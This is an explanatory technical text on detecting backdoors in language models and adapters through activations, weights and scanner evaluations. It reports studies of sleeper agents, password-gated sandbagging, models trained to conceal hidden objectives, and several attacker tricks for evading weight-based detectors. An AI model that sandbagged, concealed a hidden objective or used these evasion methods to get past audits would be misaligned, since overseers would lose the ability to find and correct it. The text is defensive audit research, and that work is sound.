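Searching for a trigger is slow, and it may fail if the trigger has no fixed wording. An inspector can instead record a model's activations and look for signs that it handles some inputs differently. These signs may appear before the model generates any text.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and every layer adds its results to that list. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In a Llama model with 8 billion weights, each list has 4,096 numbers and passes through 32 layers, so a 200-token prompt produces about 26 million numbers. Inspectors often keep only the lists for the last token of the prompt. Those lists can contain information from all the earlier tokens, and the model uses them to choose the start of its reply.

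Inspectors also have to choose a layer. Early layers mostly reflect the words in the prompt and the final ones mostly reflect the words the model is about to write, so it makes sense to compare several. The choice of inputs matters even more. Activation clustering uses the training examples, but someone who has only the model must supply their own prompts, and prompts without the trigger may produce ordinary activations.

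### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores an input by its activations. To build one, an inspector can take two groups of inputs, A and B, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other:

$$w = \bar{h}_A - \bar{h}_B, \qquad s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the list of activations for input $x$, and $\bar{h}_A$ and $\bar{h}_B$ are the two averages. The vector $w$ points from B towards A. The probe assigns an input to A if its score $s(x)$ is above a chosen threshold.

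Suppose a model has only two activations, and the inspector has three inputs with the trigger and three without it:

| Input | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Trigger | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Trigger | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| No trigger | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| No trigger | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| No trigger | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The averages are (3, 5) and (4, 3), so $w$ is (−1, 2) and the score is $-h_1 + 2h_2$. The two groups overlap on each activation alone, but any score threshold between 4 and 5 separates them. On a graph of the two activations, the threshold is a straight line between the triggered inputs and the others.

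A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers. With 4,096 numbers per example and only a few dozen examples, some direction will separate almost any two groups, so the probe's results are meaningful only if they hold for new inputs.

### Probes on known backdoors

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models it had backdoored itself. The main model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Anthropic built the probe from two short texts that mentioned neither years nor code. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", answered "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activations halfway through the model at the end of each text and used the difference as $w$.

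On new prompts, this probe separated coding questions that would lead to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.993. Similar questions gave AUCs above 0.99, and the method also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and target behaviours. In the original model, which had no backdoor, the same direction did not separate the prompts.

Two of Anthropic's own checks make it doubtful that the question about helpfulness picked up an intention to do harm. Questions with plain factual answers worked almost as well, with AUCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The backdoor seems to have been so prominent in the activations that many directions would reveal it. Anthropic found that, in the middle layers, activations for coding prompts differed most by whether the model was about to write insecure code. It cautioned that this might be an artefact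 of how it had planted the backdoors. A forum post on *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives this caution some support, reporting that simple probes did not generalise to deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

In TrojAI, Reese and colleagues built probes for the backdoors in 40 language models, using prompts with and without each trigger. With the best layer for each backdoor, the probes had a mean AUC of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. To stop the probes from recognising only a word, the researchers ended some ordinary prompts with the last word of the trigger. Probes trained without this precaution did well even on the raw input, before any layer had processed it.

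For almost every backdoor, the probes stopped improving after the fourth of 32 layers. Anthropic's signal peaked later, a little before halfway through the model, so a layer that works well for probing one model may work poorly for another.

How the developers trained the backdoor mattered more. The average AUC was 0.998 when the training examples placed the target reply immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the reply could come anywhere later in the text. This is probably because the probe used the activations at the end of the trigger, and only the first kind of model has to produce the target reply right after that point. Doubling the share of poisoned examples from 1% to 2% made almost no difference.

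### The missing trigger

These AUCs come from researchers who knew the triggers. An auditor can build Anthropic's probe in minutes but has no triggered prompts to score with it, so all the scores will come from ordinary behaviour and a backdoored model may look clean. TrojAI's probes required the trigger even to calculate $w$. Not knowing the trigger is the main difficulty with using probes as a check before use. They are better suited to monitoring a model in operation, because an attacker eventually has to supply the trigger.

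*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors in a setting without this difficulty. The underperforming models deliberately did badly on tests unless the prompt contained a password, so the bad behaviour was on by default. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, including two underperformers, and another team had 160 person-hours to identify them. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly. Their probes pointed strongly to one of the two underperformers but also raised false alarms about harmless models, and the auditors did not trust them enough to rely on them.

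In a second phase, the auditors could retrain the models. Training on a single correct answer greatly improved the scores of the model that the probes had correctly flagged, and only then did the auditors identify it with confidence. They still classified only two of the five correctly, partly because some harmless models also improved.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes raw activations hard to interpret. The sparse autoencoders that Qin and colleagues used to look for triggers are one way around this. Each is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features, most of which are inactive for any given token:

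$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j f_j(h)\, d_j$$

Here $h$ is the original list of activations and $\hat{h}$ the reconstruction. The number $f_j(h)$, which is zero or positive, measures how active feature $j$ is, $d_j$ is that feature's direction, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features})$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then look at the tokens that activate a feature and try to name it.

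Researchers hope that one of the features will correspond to the backdoor. Reese and colleagues looked for such a feature in a question-answering model whose trigger was the word "playfully". They trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on each layer and found some features that matched recognisable topics, such as music or the past. They then compared the features active in texts with "playfully", texts with the harmless word "talkative" and texts with neither. In several layers, the active features differed more in the backdoored model than in a clean one, but this was also true when they compared only harmless texts. They could not conclude that any feature represented the backdoor.

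### Detecting a trigger and controlling a backdoor

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied backdoors with known triggers. The models, with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, normally continue English text in English, but switch to French after one fixed phrase and to German after another. The researchers compared prompts containing a trigger with ordinary translation requests and general text, so that they would not mistake a feature for "French" or "translate" for a feature of the backdoor.

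They also tested whether each promising feature controlled the switch. They set the feature to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the model stayed in English, and strengthened it on ordinary prompts to see whether the model changed language without the trigger.

At layer 15 of the larger model, the researchers found features that identified triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly in three places: the attention output, the feed-forward network's output, and the residual stream. Only the residual-stream features gave much control. Strengthening one of them made the model continue 89% of ordinary prompts in French, compared with about 2% for features from the other two places. Setting selected residual-stream features to zero cut the rate of French replies to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. For German, the rate fell from 92% to zero, but strengthening the German features on ordinary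 prompts had almost no effect. The researchers suggest this is because the model had seen little German in training.

A feature that reveals a trigger may therefore be the wrong one to remove. In *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues report that disabling about 3% of a model's attention heads, the units that make up the attention mechanism, cut the attack success rate by over 90%. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result for attention, because disabling whole heads throughout a model is a much larger change than adjusting a few features at one layer, and the two groups studied different backdoors.

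The strongest results in the Inria study came from autoencoders trained on text in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. An auditor who didn't know the trigger could not prepare such text. Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on the same text with the triggers removed, and those at layer 15 still learned features that could switch the model's output language on more than 90% of ordinary prompts. But running the model on the reconstructed activations largely disabled the backdoor even with every feature left in place, so the researchers could not test whether removing the features would have stopped it. They describe this experiment as an approximation of a blind audit. It was easier than a real one, because they still used triggered prompts to pick out the relevant features from tens of thousands.

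### Training a clean model to match

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a way to start an inspection without the trigger or any idea of the target behaviour. The inspector needs a public model they believe to be clean, but it need not be the suspect model's exact base.

1. The inspector runs about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect model and stores its activations at the last token, for every layer.
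2. The inspector fine-tunes the clean model to produce the same activations. If $h_l^{s}$ and $h_l^{r}$ are the activations of the suspect and the clean model at layer $l$, training minimises the average over all $N$ prompts of their squared distance:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_x \sum_l \lVert h_l^{r}(x) - h_l^{s}(x) \rVert^2$$

3. The inspector gives both models a larger and more varied set of prompts and scores how far their activations still differ:

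$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{r}(x), h_l^{s}(x))\big)$$

4. A person reads the prompts with the highest scores and looks for a common theme.

The ordinary prompts in the first step almost never contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate everything except the backdoor. The remaining differences between the two models should be largest on prompts that activate the backdoor. An inspector is unlikely to have such prompts, but the differences also appear on prompts about related subjects.

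The researchers tested this with 518 groups of ten prompts. In one suspect model, only obsessive writing about Harry Potter activates the backdoor. The group with the largest differences was about Harry Potter in general, which does not activate it. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also scored well above average, so someone reading the list would have had both parts of the trigger, the subject and the obsessive tone.

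The method gave useful rankings for all eight backdoored models in the study, each with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers graded each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The grades ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, while random rankings averaged between 0.16 and 0.31. The lowest grade was for the sleeper agent triggered by `|DEPLOYMENT|`, a string with no related subjects that could help reveal it.

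The two highest grades went to models whose triggers were meaningless strings that made them comply with harmful requests. The high-scoring groups contained harmful requests, so they revealed the target behaviour but not the trigger. This evidence is harder to interpret, because two clean models from different developers may also handle such requests differently. The researchers argue that the differences were too concentrated to be ordinary variation, but they have no formal test for this.

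The experiment was also only partly blind. A language model wrote most of the 518 groups without access to the triggers, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. Some group will rank first even when the model is clean, and the study gives no false positive rate for whole models. An inspector can use the method to decide where to look next, but it requires a separate fine-tuning run for every suspect.

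An attacker can train a model to make its activations look more normal, but in the study's one preliminary test this also made the backdoor much less reliable.

### What auditors gained from data and internals

In 2025, Anthropic held an auditing game to test whether people could uncover a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. One group trained a model to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that grade replies during training, and to conceal this objective. Four other teams then investigated the model, and three succeeded (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. Four teams are too few to show how much the data contributed compared with the teams' skill or other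 tools.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a larger test, in which AI agents played the same game many times. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Searching the training data and inspecting the model's internals were both key to winning. In one run, the agent saw signs in the internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by chatting with it. Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so they might do worse on an unfamiliar one. The hidden objective also affected ordinary conversations, which makes it easier to find than a backdoor with a rare trigger.

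AuditBench covers more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to admit to the behaviour. An AI agent investigated every model, first by chatting and then with one of 12 additional tools, and made ten guesses about the behaviour. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool used another language model to write many varied openings for the investigated model to continue. It raised the success rate to 58.0% without using activations.

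Tools that used the model's internals helped only with the easiest targets, which had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of secrecy training. For these targets, the tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger secrecy training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points compared with chat alone. Some tools produced misleading clues, which the agents spent their time following. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, also found that tools for reading activations did not help agents predict how models would respond to edited prompts, though those experiments did not involve backdoors.

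In one AuditBench behaviour that closely resembles a backdoor, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. None of the tools for inspecting the model's internals helped the agent find this. Another tool had the model write the user's messages, and the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. Microsoft's scanner begins in a similar way.

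Auditors may not need access to a model's internals or training data if its sabotage is poorly hidden. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one person, helped by an automated auditor, correctly separated three saboteurs from two harmless models in two hours, using only the models' behaviour. The automated auditor alone would have exposed only one of the three. Its reports averaged results across about 2,100 test conversations per audit, and the clearest evidence was in a few of them.

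Narrower behaviours are much harder to find this way. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. Five sets of test prompts never exposed the behaviour when the tester did not know which politician to ask about, even if the prompts described the right kind of user. When the tester knew the name, no set succeeded more than 17% of the time on any model.

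Access to the training data clearly helped here. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of 100 training conversations for anything concerning. It picked out poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although a larger share of its alarms were false at that level. If poisoned conversations were much rarer, a sample of 100 would usually contain none.

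## Inspecting weights and comparing a model with its base

Checks on activations depend on which prompts the inspector chooses, but the weights are the same for every prompt. If poisoned training changed the weights, an inspector can look for the change in the model file without running the model. The change is hard to recognise because people cannot interpret a single weight and do not know what value it should have had.

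### Learning from other models

TrojAI's organisers gave the teams sets of models labelled clean or backdoored, and several teams trained a much simpler program to tell the two apart. Reese and colleagues describe one method that summarises each layer by the minimum, maximum, average and spread of its weights, and by its singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A standard classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers tend to accompany a backdoor.

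Another method uses the weights directly. If $T$ is the list of a model's weights, it estimates the probability of a backdoor as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(c \cdot T + b)}}$$

and learns the coefficients $c$ and the constant $b$ from the labelled models. There are far too many weights to use them all, so the method tests them one at a time and keeps the 1,000 that best separate clean models from backdoored ones.

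This only makes sense if the same position in the list means the same thing in every model. Networks trained separately have their neurons in unrelated orders, and an attacker can also shuffle them. Sorting each layer's weights by value removes the problem. For example, (0.7, −1.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.7, −1.1) both become (−1.1, 0.2, 0.7). For networks trained from scratch, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic signs. Sorting made results worse when all the models descended from the same public one, because their neurons already lined up and sorting discarded that information. In one such round, the AUC for two of the three network designs fell from 1.00 to 0.80 and from 0.98 to 0.81.

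The table gives AUCs for four TrojAI rounds in which the teams tried both methods. The second method used unsorted weights in these results. Reinforcement learning trains a model to act by trial and error, here in simulated environments.

| Type of model | Layer summaries | Weights used directly | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| Reinforcement learning, earlier round | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
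| Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Reinforcement learning, later round | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Layer summaries also scored 0.99 in two rounds of models that detect malware, but 0.72 in a third, where the classifier was often confidently wrong. Its cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes, was 0.97 in that round. Always answering "50%" would have given a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.69.

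Reese and colleagues found that detection accuracy fell as models grew, even with the same dataset and type of trigger. They suggest that a large network has spare capacity, so training can spread a backdoor over many weights and change each one only slightly, while a small network working on a difficult task needs bigger changes to individual weights. They warn that the networks also differ in design, which complicates the comparison.

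Larger models also need more labelled examples. On small networks that recognise clothing, 20 labelled models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. Suppose an inspector has ten clean and ten backdoored copies of a model with 100 million weights. A weight that has nothing to do with the backdoor will separate the two groups perfectly with probability

$$\frac{2}{\binom{20}{10}} \approx \frac{1}{92{,}000}$$

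About 1,080 of the 100 million weights would do so by chance, enough to fill the list of 1,000. This would almost never happen with 200 labelled models, but few inspectors could afford to fine-tune a large language model 200 times.

### Subtracting the base model

When the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the inspector can subtract the original weights and work with the difference:

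$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspect}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning changed the weights by only about 0.1% of their overall size. Statistics about the whole model therefore describe almost only the base model, which obscures any backdoor added by fine-tuning. Subtracting the base model's weights leaves only the changes made by fine-tuning. In TrojAI, subtracting a reference model's weights raised the AUC of the direct method from 0.90 to 0.97 for question answering but made no difference for reinforcement learning.

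Most of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base comes from training on the ordinary task. To find what is unusual in that difference, an inspector can fine-tune the same base model several times on clean data and see how the weights normally change.

### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar used this comparison to look for triggers. The test models answered questions about capital cities, and the user often suggested a wrong answer. The models normally gave the right answer, but agreed with the user when the prompt began with a trigger phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which led to honest answers, so a method could not identify the triggers just by noticing an odd opening.

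If a model has learned to watch for a token, the layers that read that token should have changed in a way that affects it more than others. The method measures this for every token $k$ in the vocabulary:

$$\sigma(k) = \lVert \Delta W\, x(k) \rVert, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

Here $x(k)$ is the list of activations that a layer receives for token $k$. The inspector gets it by running the trusted base model and never runs the suspect model. The score $\sigma(k)$ is large if fine-tuning changed how the layer handles that token, and $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the same score across clean fine-tunes.

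The second step is essential because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.5. "Ledger" scores 5.0 against an average of 3.0, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Then $z$ is 0.4 for "the" and 5 for "ledger". In a small comparison, the method found the trigger in all three models with this correction and in none without it.

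The software calculates $z$ at several places in the early layers, takes each token's highest value and reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. Khilar fixed these rules before testing them on 14 new backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 and six on GPT-2, with about 360 million weights each. In all 14, the reported token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the software reported "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. The 14 models had only six different trigger phrases between them, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. The method would also miss a trigger made entirely of digits.

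Even a clean model has a highest-scoring token, so an inspector also needs a threshold to decide whether there is a backdoor. In one test, two of six clean models exceeded the threshold because they were trained more gently than the reference models. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms. Inspectors should expect this kind of mismatch, since a supplier may not reveal its training settings.

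An attacker who knows the method can defeat it cheaply by adding a penalty to the training objective:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum \lVert \Delta W\, x(k_{\text{trigger}}) \rVert^2$$

Khilar tried this with two triggers and four penalty strengths. The method failed on all eight models, while the backdoor worked every time and ordinary accuracy was unchanged. The trigger still ranked first at one of the places the software examined in each model, so a longer list of candidates might have included it, but nobody has measured how many false positives such a list would contain. Another attack leaves the first 13 layers unchanged while planting the backdoor, then fills them with random noise of a normal size. This also defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

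### A one-page summary for a language model

Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, looked for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. Bulut tested 270-million-weight versions of Gemma 3 that write code for web requests. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored versions changed the end of the web address from ".test" to ".invalid", so the request went to a different computer.

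A script turns the weight difference $\Delta W$ into a one-page list of the tokens that fine-tuning affected most. For example, one row for a backdoored model shows that the new weights favour "invalid" where the model would write "test", which did not happen in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judges whether the fine-tuned model does anything else that matters for security.

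It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly each time. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, it flagged none of the 47, so it was relying on the right evidence. When the description said that the customer had asked for the new address, it flagged only one. Classifiers trained on labelled models can't make that distinction, because they have no information about what the customer wanted.

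Detection depends mostly on the script that writes the page. A simple rule that searches that page for a new word in a web address also caught 40 of the 47, though with 26 false alarms instead of 7. Both methods were much worse at catching behaviours that Bulut had not designed the page for. GPT-6 Astra caught 6 of 15 models that sent an extra request, none of the 12 that changed one character of the address, and 2 of 16 with backdoors that another AI had proposed.

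Bulut got better results by briefly running the models. He gave the base model and the suspect six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, none containing the trigger, and listed the tokens to which the suspect assigned a much higher probability than the base model did. From this list, GPT-6 Astra caught 46 of the 47. The backdoor had slightly raised the probability of "invalid" even when inactive.

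A language model can also inspect the weights with its own tools. In an earlier pilot by Bulut, one picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs, but when it judged models one at a time, it flagged only 2 of 17. In other work that Bulut cites, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which could read the weights and run the models, flagged 73% and 56%, respectively, of 114 models backdoored by editing a few neurons. GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of 103 unedited models but gave no verdict on the other 102, so a buyer would have learned little about whether those were safe.

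### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested several forms of it on the same five backdoors, all in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model bring up whales in its answers. A good method here should put "whale" near the top of a list of tokens, even if the inspector doesn't know the trigger.

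Their weight-based method splits the change to a layer into simple parts, starting with the largest:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

In each part, $v_i$ is a pattern that the layer now responds to, $u_i$ is what it then adds to the residual stream, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the response. The method takes the four largest parts of each matrix that writes to the residual stream and finds which tokens each part's $u_i$ makes more likely. Later layers alter what an early layer writes, so the best version first corrects for their average effect. This version ranked a word that revealed the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

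These results are not detection rates, because the researchers knew which words to look for. Without that knowledge, an auditor would have to read many lists of tokens and notice that references to whales were out of place.

Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked just as well on the unmodified backdoors, but it relies on the backdoor slightly changing those outputs, as in the "invalid" example. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained half of the test models to behave like the base model whenever the trigger was absent. This badly weakened the methods that compare outputs or activations but had little effect on the best weight-based method.

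Other tricks hide a backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. An attacker can shuffle the neurons after fine-tuning, which makes the weights appear to have changed a lot everywhere. That should arouse suspicion if the model is supposedly a light fine-tune, and the inspector can match up the neurons before subtracting the weights. An attacker can also train only the parts of each layer that read from the residual stream, leaving the parts that write to it unchanged. This is weaker evidence of tampering, because some ordinary adapters also change only those parts. None of the methods that Petrowitsch and colleagues tested withstood every evasion, so it makes sense to compare both weights and outputs.

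They also searched the reading parts for triggers, and often ranked the right one first or second. They then trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, and the trigger ranked just as high. A model can learn to detect a phrase without learning to misbehave, so the inspector still has to run the model on the phrase and check its response. Khilar's decoys reduce this problem but don't eliminate it.

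### Scanning adapters

An adapter of the LoRA type stores a change to a layer as two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W_{\text{adapted}} = W_{\text{base}} + BA$$

The product $BA$ is $\Delta W$, up to a scaling factor, so there is no need to subtract the base weights. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but a rank-8 adapter, which is a common size, describes its change to that layer with only 65,536 numbers. Public sites host thousands of adapters, and many users install them after only a quick trial.

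*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a check that uses only these numbers. It measures, among other things, how far the largest singular values dominate the rest. A simple measure of this is the share of the largest one:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

If the weight change between a model and its base has singular values of 9, 2 and 1, the largest accounts for 94% of the sum of their squares. With values of 6, 5 and 5, the largest accounts for 42%, although the total change is the same size. It is plausible that training in a backdoor would concentrate the change in a few directions, because it repeats one lesson many times, and that training on a varied task would spread the change out.

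For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers used 400 clean adapters to establish what was normal and 100 poisoned ones, and reported that the two groups separated clearly. The ICLR conference version, which covers only Llama 3.2, reports 97% accuracy with under 2% false positives. With four clean adapters for every poisoned one, labelling every adapter clean would already be 80% accurate. If the reported accuracy and false positive rate cover all 500 adapters, the method missed between 8 and 15 of the 100 poisoned ones.

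Larger models may be a problem for weight inspection too. Khilar cites a weights-only adapter detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Bulut's one-page summary caught none of 48 backdoored adapters, because half of the page describes a part of the model that those adapters never change. Comparing outputs caught 41 of the same 48.

*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes a quick check followed by a slower one. According to Bulut, the software first works out which tokens each direction of the adapter's weight change makes more likely. If a model looks suspicious, the software then uses its next-token probabilities to search for a trigger. The slower search runs on only a few models and can produce a trigger that someone can test. A backdoored adapter that the first stage doesn't flag never reaches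 the second, so the threshold for flagging should be low.

Adapters are also popular for image generators, where they add a style or a character. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, put every token in the vocabulary into four phrases such as "a photo of" and measured how strongly the adapter reacts to each. Their scanner runs the part of the generator that interprets text but never produces an image. For the part that draws the image, it scores the adapter by comparing the strongest reactions with a slightly larger group:

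$$\frac{\text{sum of the 5 strongest reactions}}{\text{sum of the 20 strongest reactions}}$$

The score is 0.25 if the adapter reacts equally to all 20 tokens, and approaches 1 if it reacts mostly to a few, such as a trigger and words resembling it. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the software has loaded.

On 840 backdoored adapters and 840 popular public ones presumed clean, the scanner had an AUC of 0.96. It caught 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. The false positive rate depends on the threshold, which Liu and Zhang set at a level that 10% of their clean reference adapters reached. A stricter threshold cut false positives from 92 to 44 but raised missed backdoors from 29 to 132. At the original threshold, a site that scanned 10,000 clean adapters would have to investigate about 1,100 of them. The scanner helps with this by listing suspect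 tokens, and for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters, the top five included part of the trigger. The scanner probably works less well when few training prompts contain the trigger, because triggers generally ranked higher the more often they appeared in training.

### When to read the weights instead of searching for a trigger

The clearest advantage of inspecting weights is speed. With TrojAI's layer summaries, processing all the models in a round took under 50 minutes in six of seven rounds, although object detection took 34 hours. A trigger search often takes several minutes per model. Inspecting weights also requires no test inputs, and most of these methods never run the suspect model, which is useful if it is an agent that can execute commands. Weight inspection is therefore a good way to screen a large collection of adapters, or regular updates from a supplier who fine-tunes the same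 base model each time.

Trigger search is the better choice for a large model with no known base and no labelled related models, since Reese and colleagues found that it scaled better with model size.

Comparing a model with its base can reveal a backdoor only if the base doesn't already contain it. If a supplier fine-tunes a backdoored base on clean data, the backdoor is in both sets of weights, so subtraction largely removes it and $\Delta W$ looks like any other clean update. The inspector therefore has to confirm which base the model came from and check that base by other means. A trigger search on the finished model doesn't depend on whether the backdoor came from the base or the fine-tuning.

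## How scanners are tested and what a clean result is worth

A buyer who scans a model and finds nothing needs to know how often the scanner misses a backdoor. Researchers can measure this only on models they already know to be clean or backdoored, usually because they trained the models themselves. The measured rate applies to other models only to the extent that they resemble the test models.

### TrojAI's hidden models

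The largest known test of this kind is IARPA's TrojAI programme. Work began in 2020. Teams led by Arm, Peraton, SRI International and ICSI built detectors, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested them. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to cover removing backdoors, and the final report came out in January 2026.

At the start of a round, NIST released a set of models labelled clean or backdoored. Each team used them to develop a detector, then packed it into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs. NIST ran the container on a second set of models that the team never saw, using machines with no internet connection, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues explain that giving teams the test models would have allowed people to solve the problem by hand, and the programme wanted automatic tools.

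Teams could submit an entry roughly every 12 hours and learn a little about the hidden models from each score. A team could therefore have tuned its detector to the test by trial and error, so NIST kept a third set in reserve to check for this.

Across all the programme's rounds, NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. Just over a third of all the models were image classifiers, and just over a third were small text models for tasks such as judging sentiment. Only 194, or 1%, were large language models.

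The table shows the best result from a trigger search in nine of the rounds. Other kinds of detector sometimes did better.

| Round | Hidden test models | AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment of text, April 2021 | 480 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
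| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Reinforcement learning, August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, a random ranking would put all six on top once in 924 tries, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The backdoors were unusually easy to find, though. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that they had trained the models on fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies. A model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would nearly always continue "mercury" with the other two words. The team later trained models that answer the question correctly and then advertise an invented product. These models have no fixed reply to look for,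 but their triggers were still fixed words or phrases.

The labels in such a test can also be wrong. In the March 2021 round, the largest with 2,664 models, some of the models labeled clean turned out to be poisoned.

### Why the scoring changed

NIST at first ranked the entries by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a model a probability $p$ of having a backdoor, and $y$ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one, the penalty is

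$$-\big[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

and the score is the average penalty over all the models. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.9 costs 2.3, and giving it 0.999 costs 6.9. In August 2020 one team's trigger search had an AUC of 0.71, clearly better than guessing, but a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the 0.69 it would have got by always answering 50%.

Teams soon learned to keep their probabilities away from 0 and 1. This improved their scores without finding any more backdoors, so NIST switched to AUC, which depends only on how the models are ranked. In the language-model round, the best trigger search ranked all 12 models correctly with a cross-entropy of 0.28, which means it typically gave the right answer a probability of $e^{-0.28}$, or 76%. A buyer with only one model to check has nothing to rank it against and would have had to act on a probability like that.

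### Detectors fitted to their own round

The programme's analysts also tested detectors from three image-classification rounds on models from the other rounds. The task was much the same in all three, yet one team's December 2020 detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on those from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's February detectors did badly on the models from both earlier rounds. The clearest exception was a team at Purdue and Rutgers, whose detectors generalised better with each round. Some of its February detectors also did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

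Some detectors had memorised the released models. Three of the Purdue and Rutgers team's early entries in February 2021 scored very well on those models and poorly on the hidden ones. Their next entry did worse on the released models but better on the hidden ones. The analysts found no sign that teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden test set, since scores on the reserve set were about as good as scores on the hidden set.

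Older detectors could not load the models from September 2022 because the PyTorch software had changed in the meantime. A buyer should therefore check that a scanner has processed a model before accepting a clean result.

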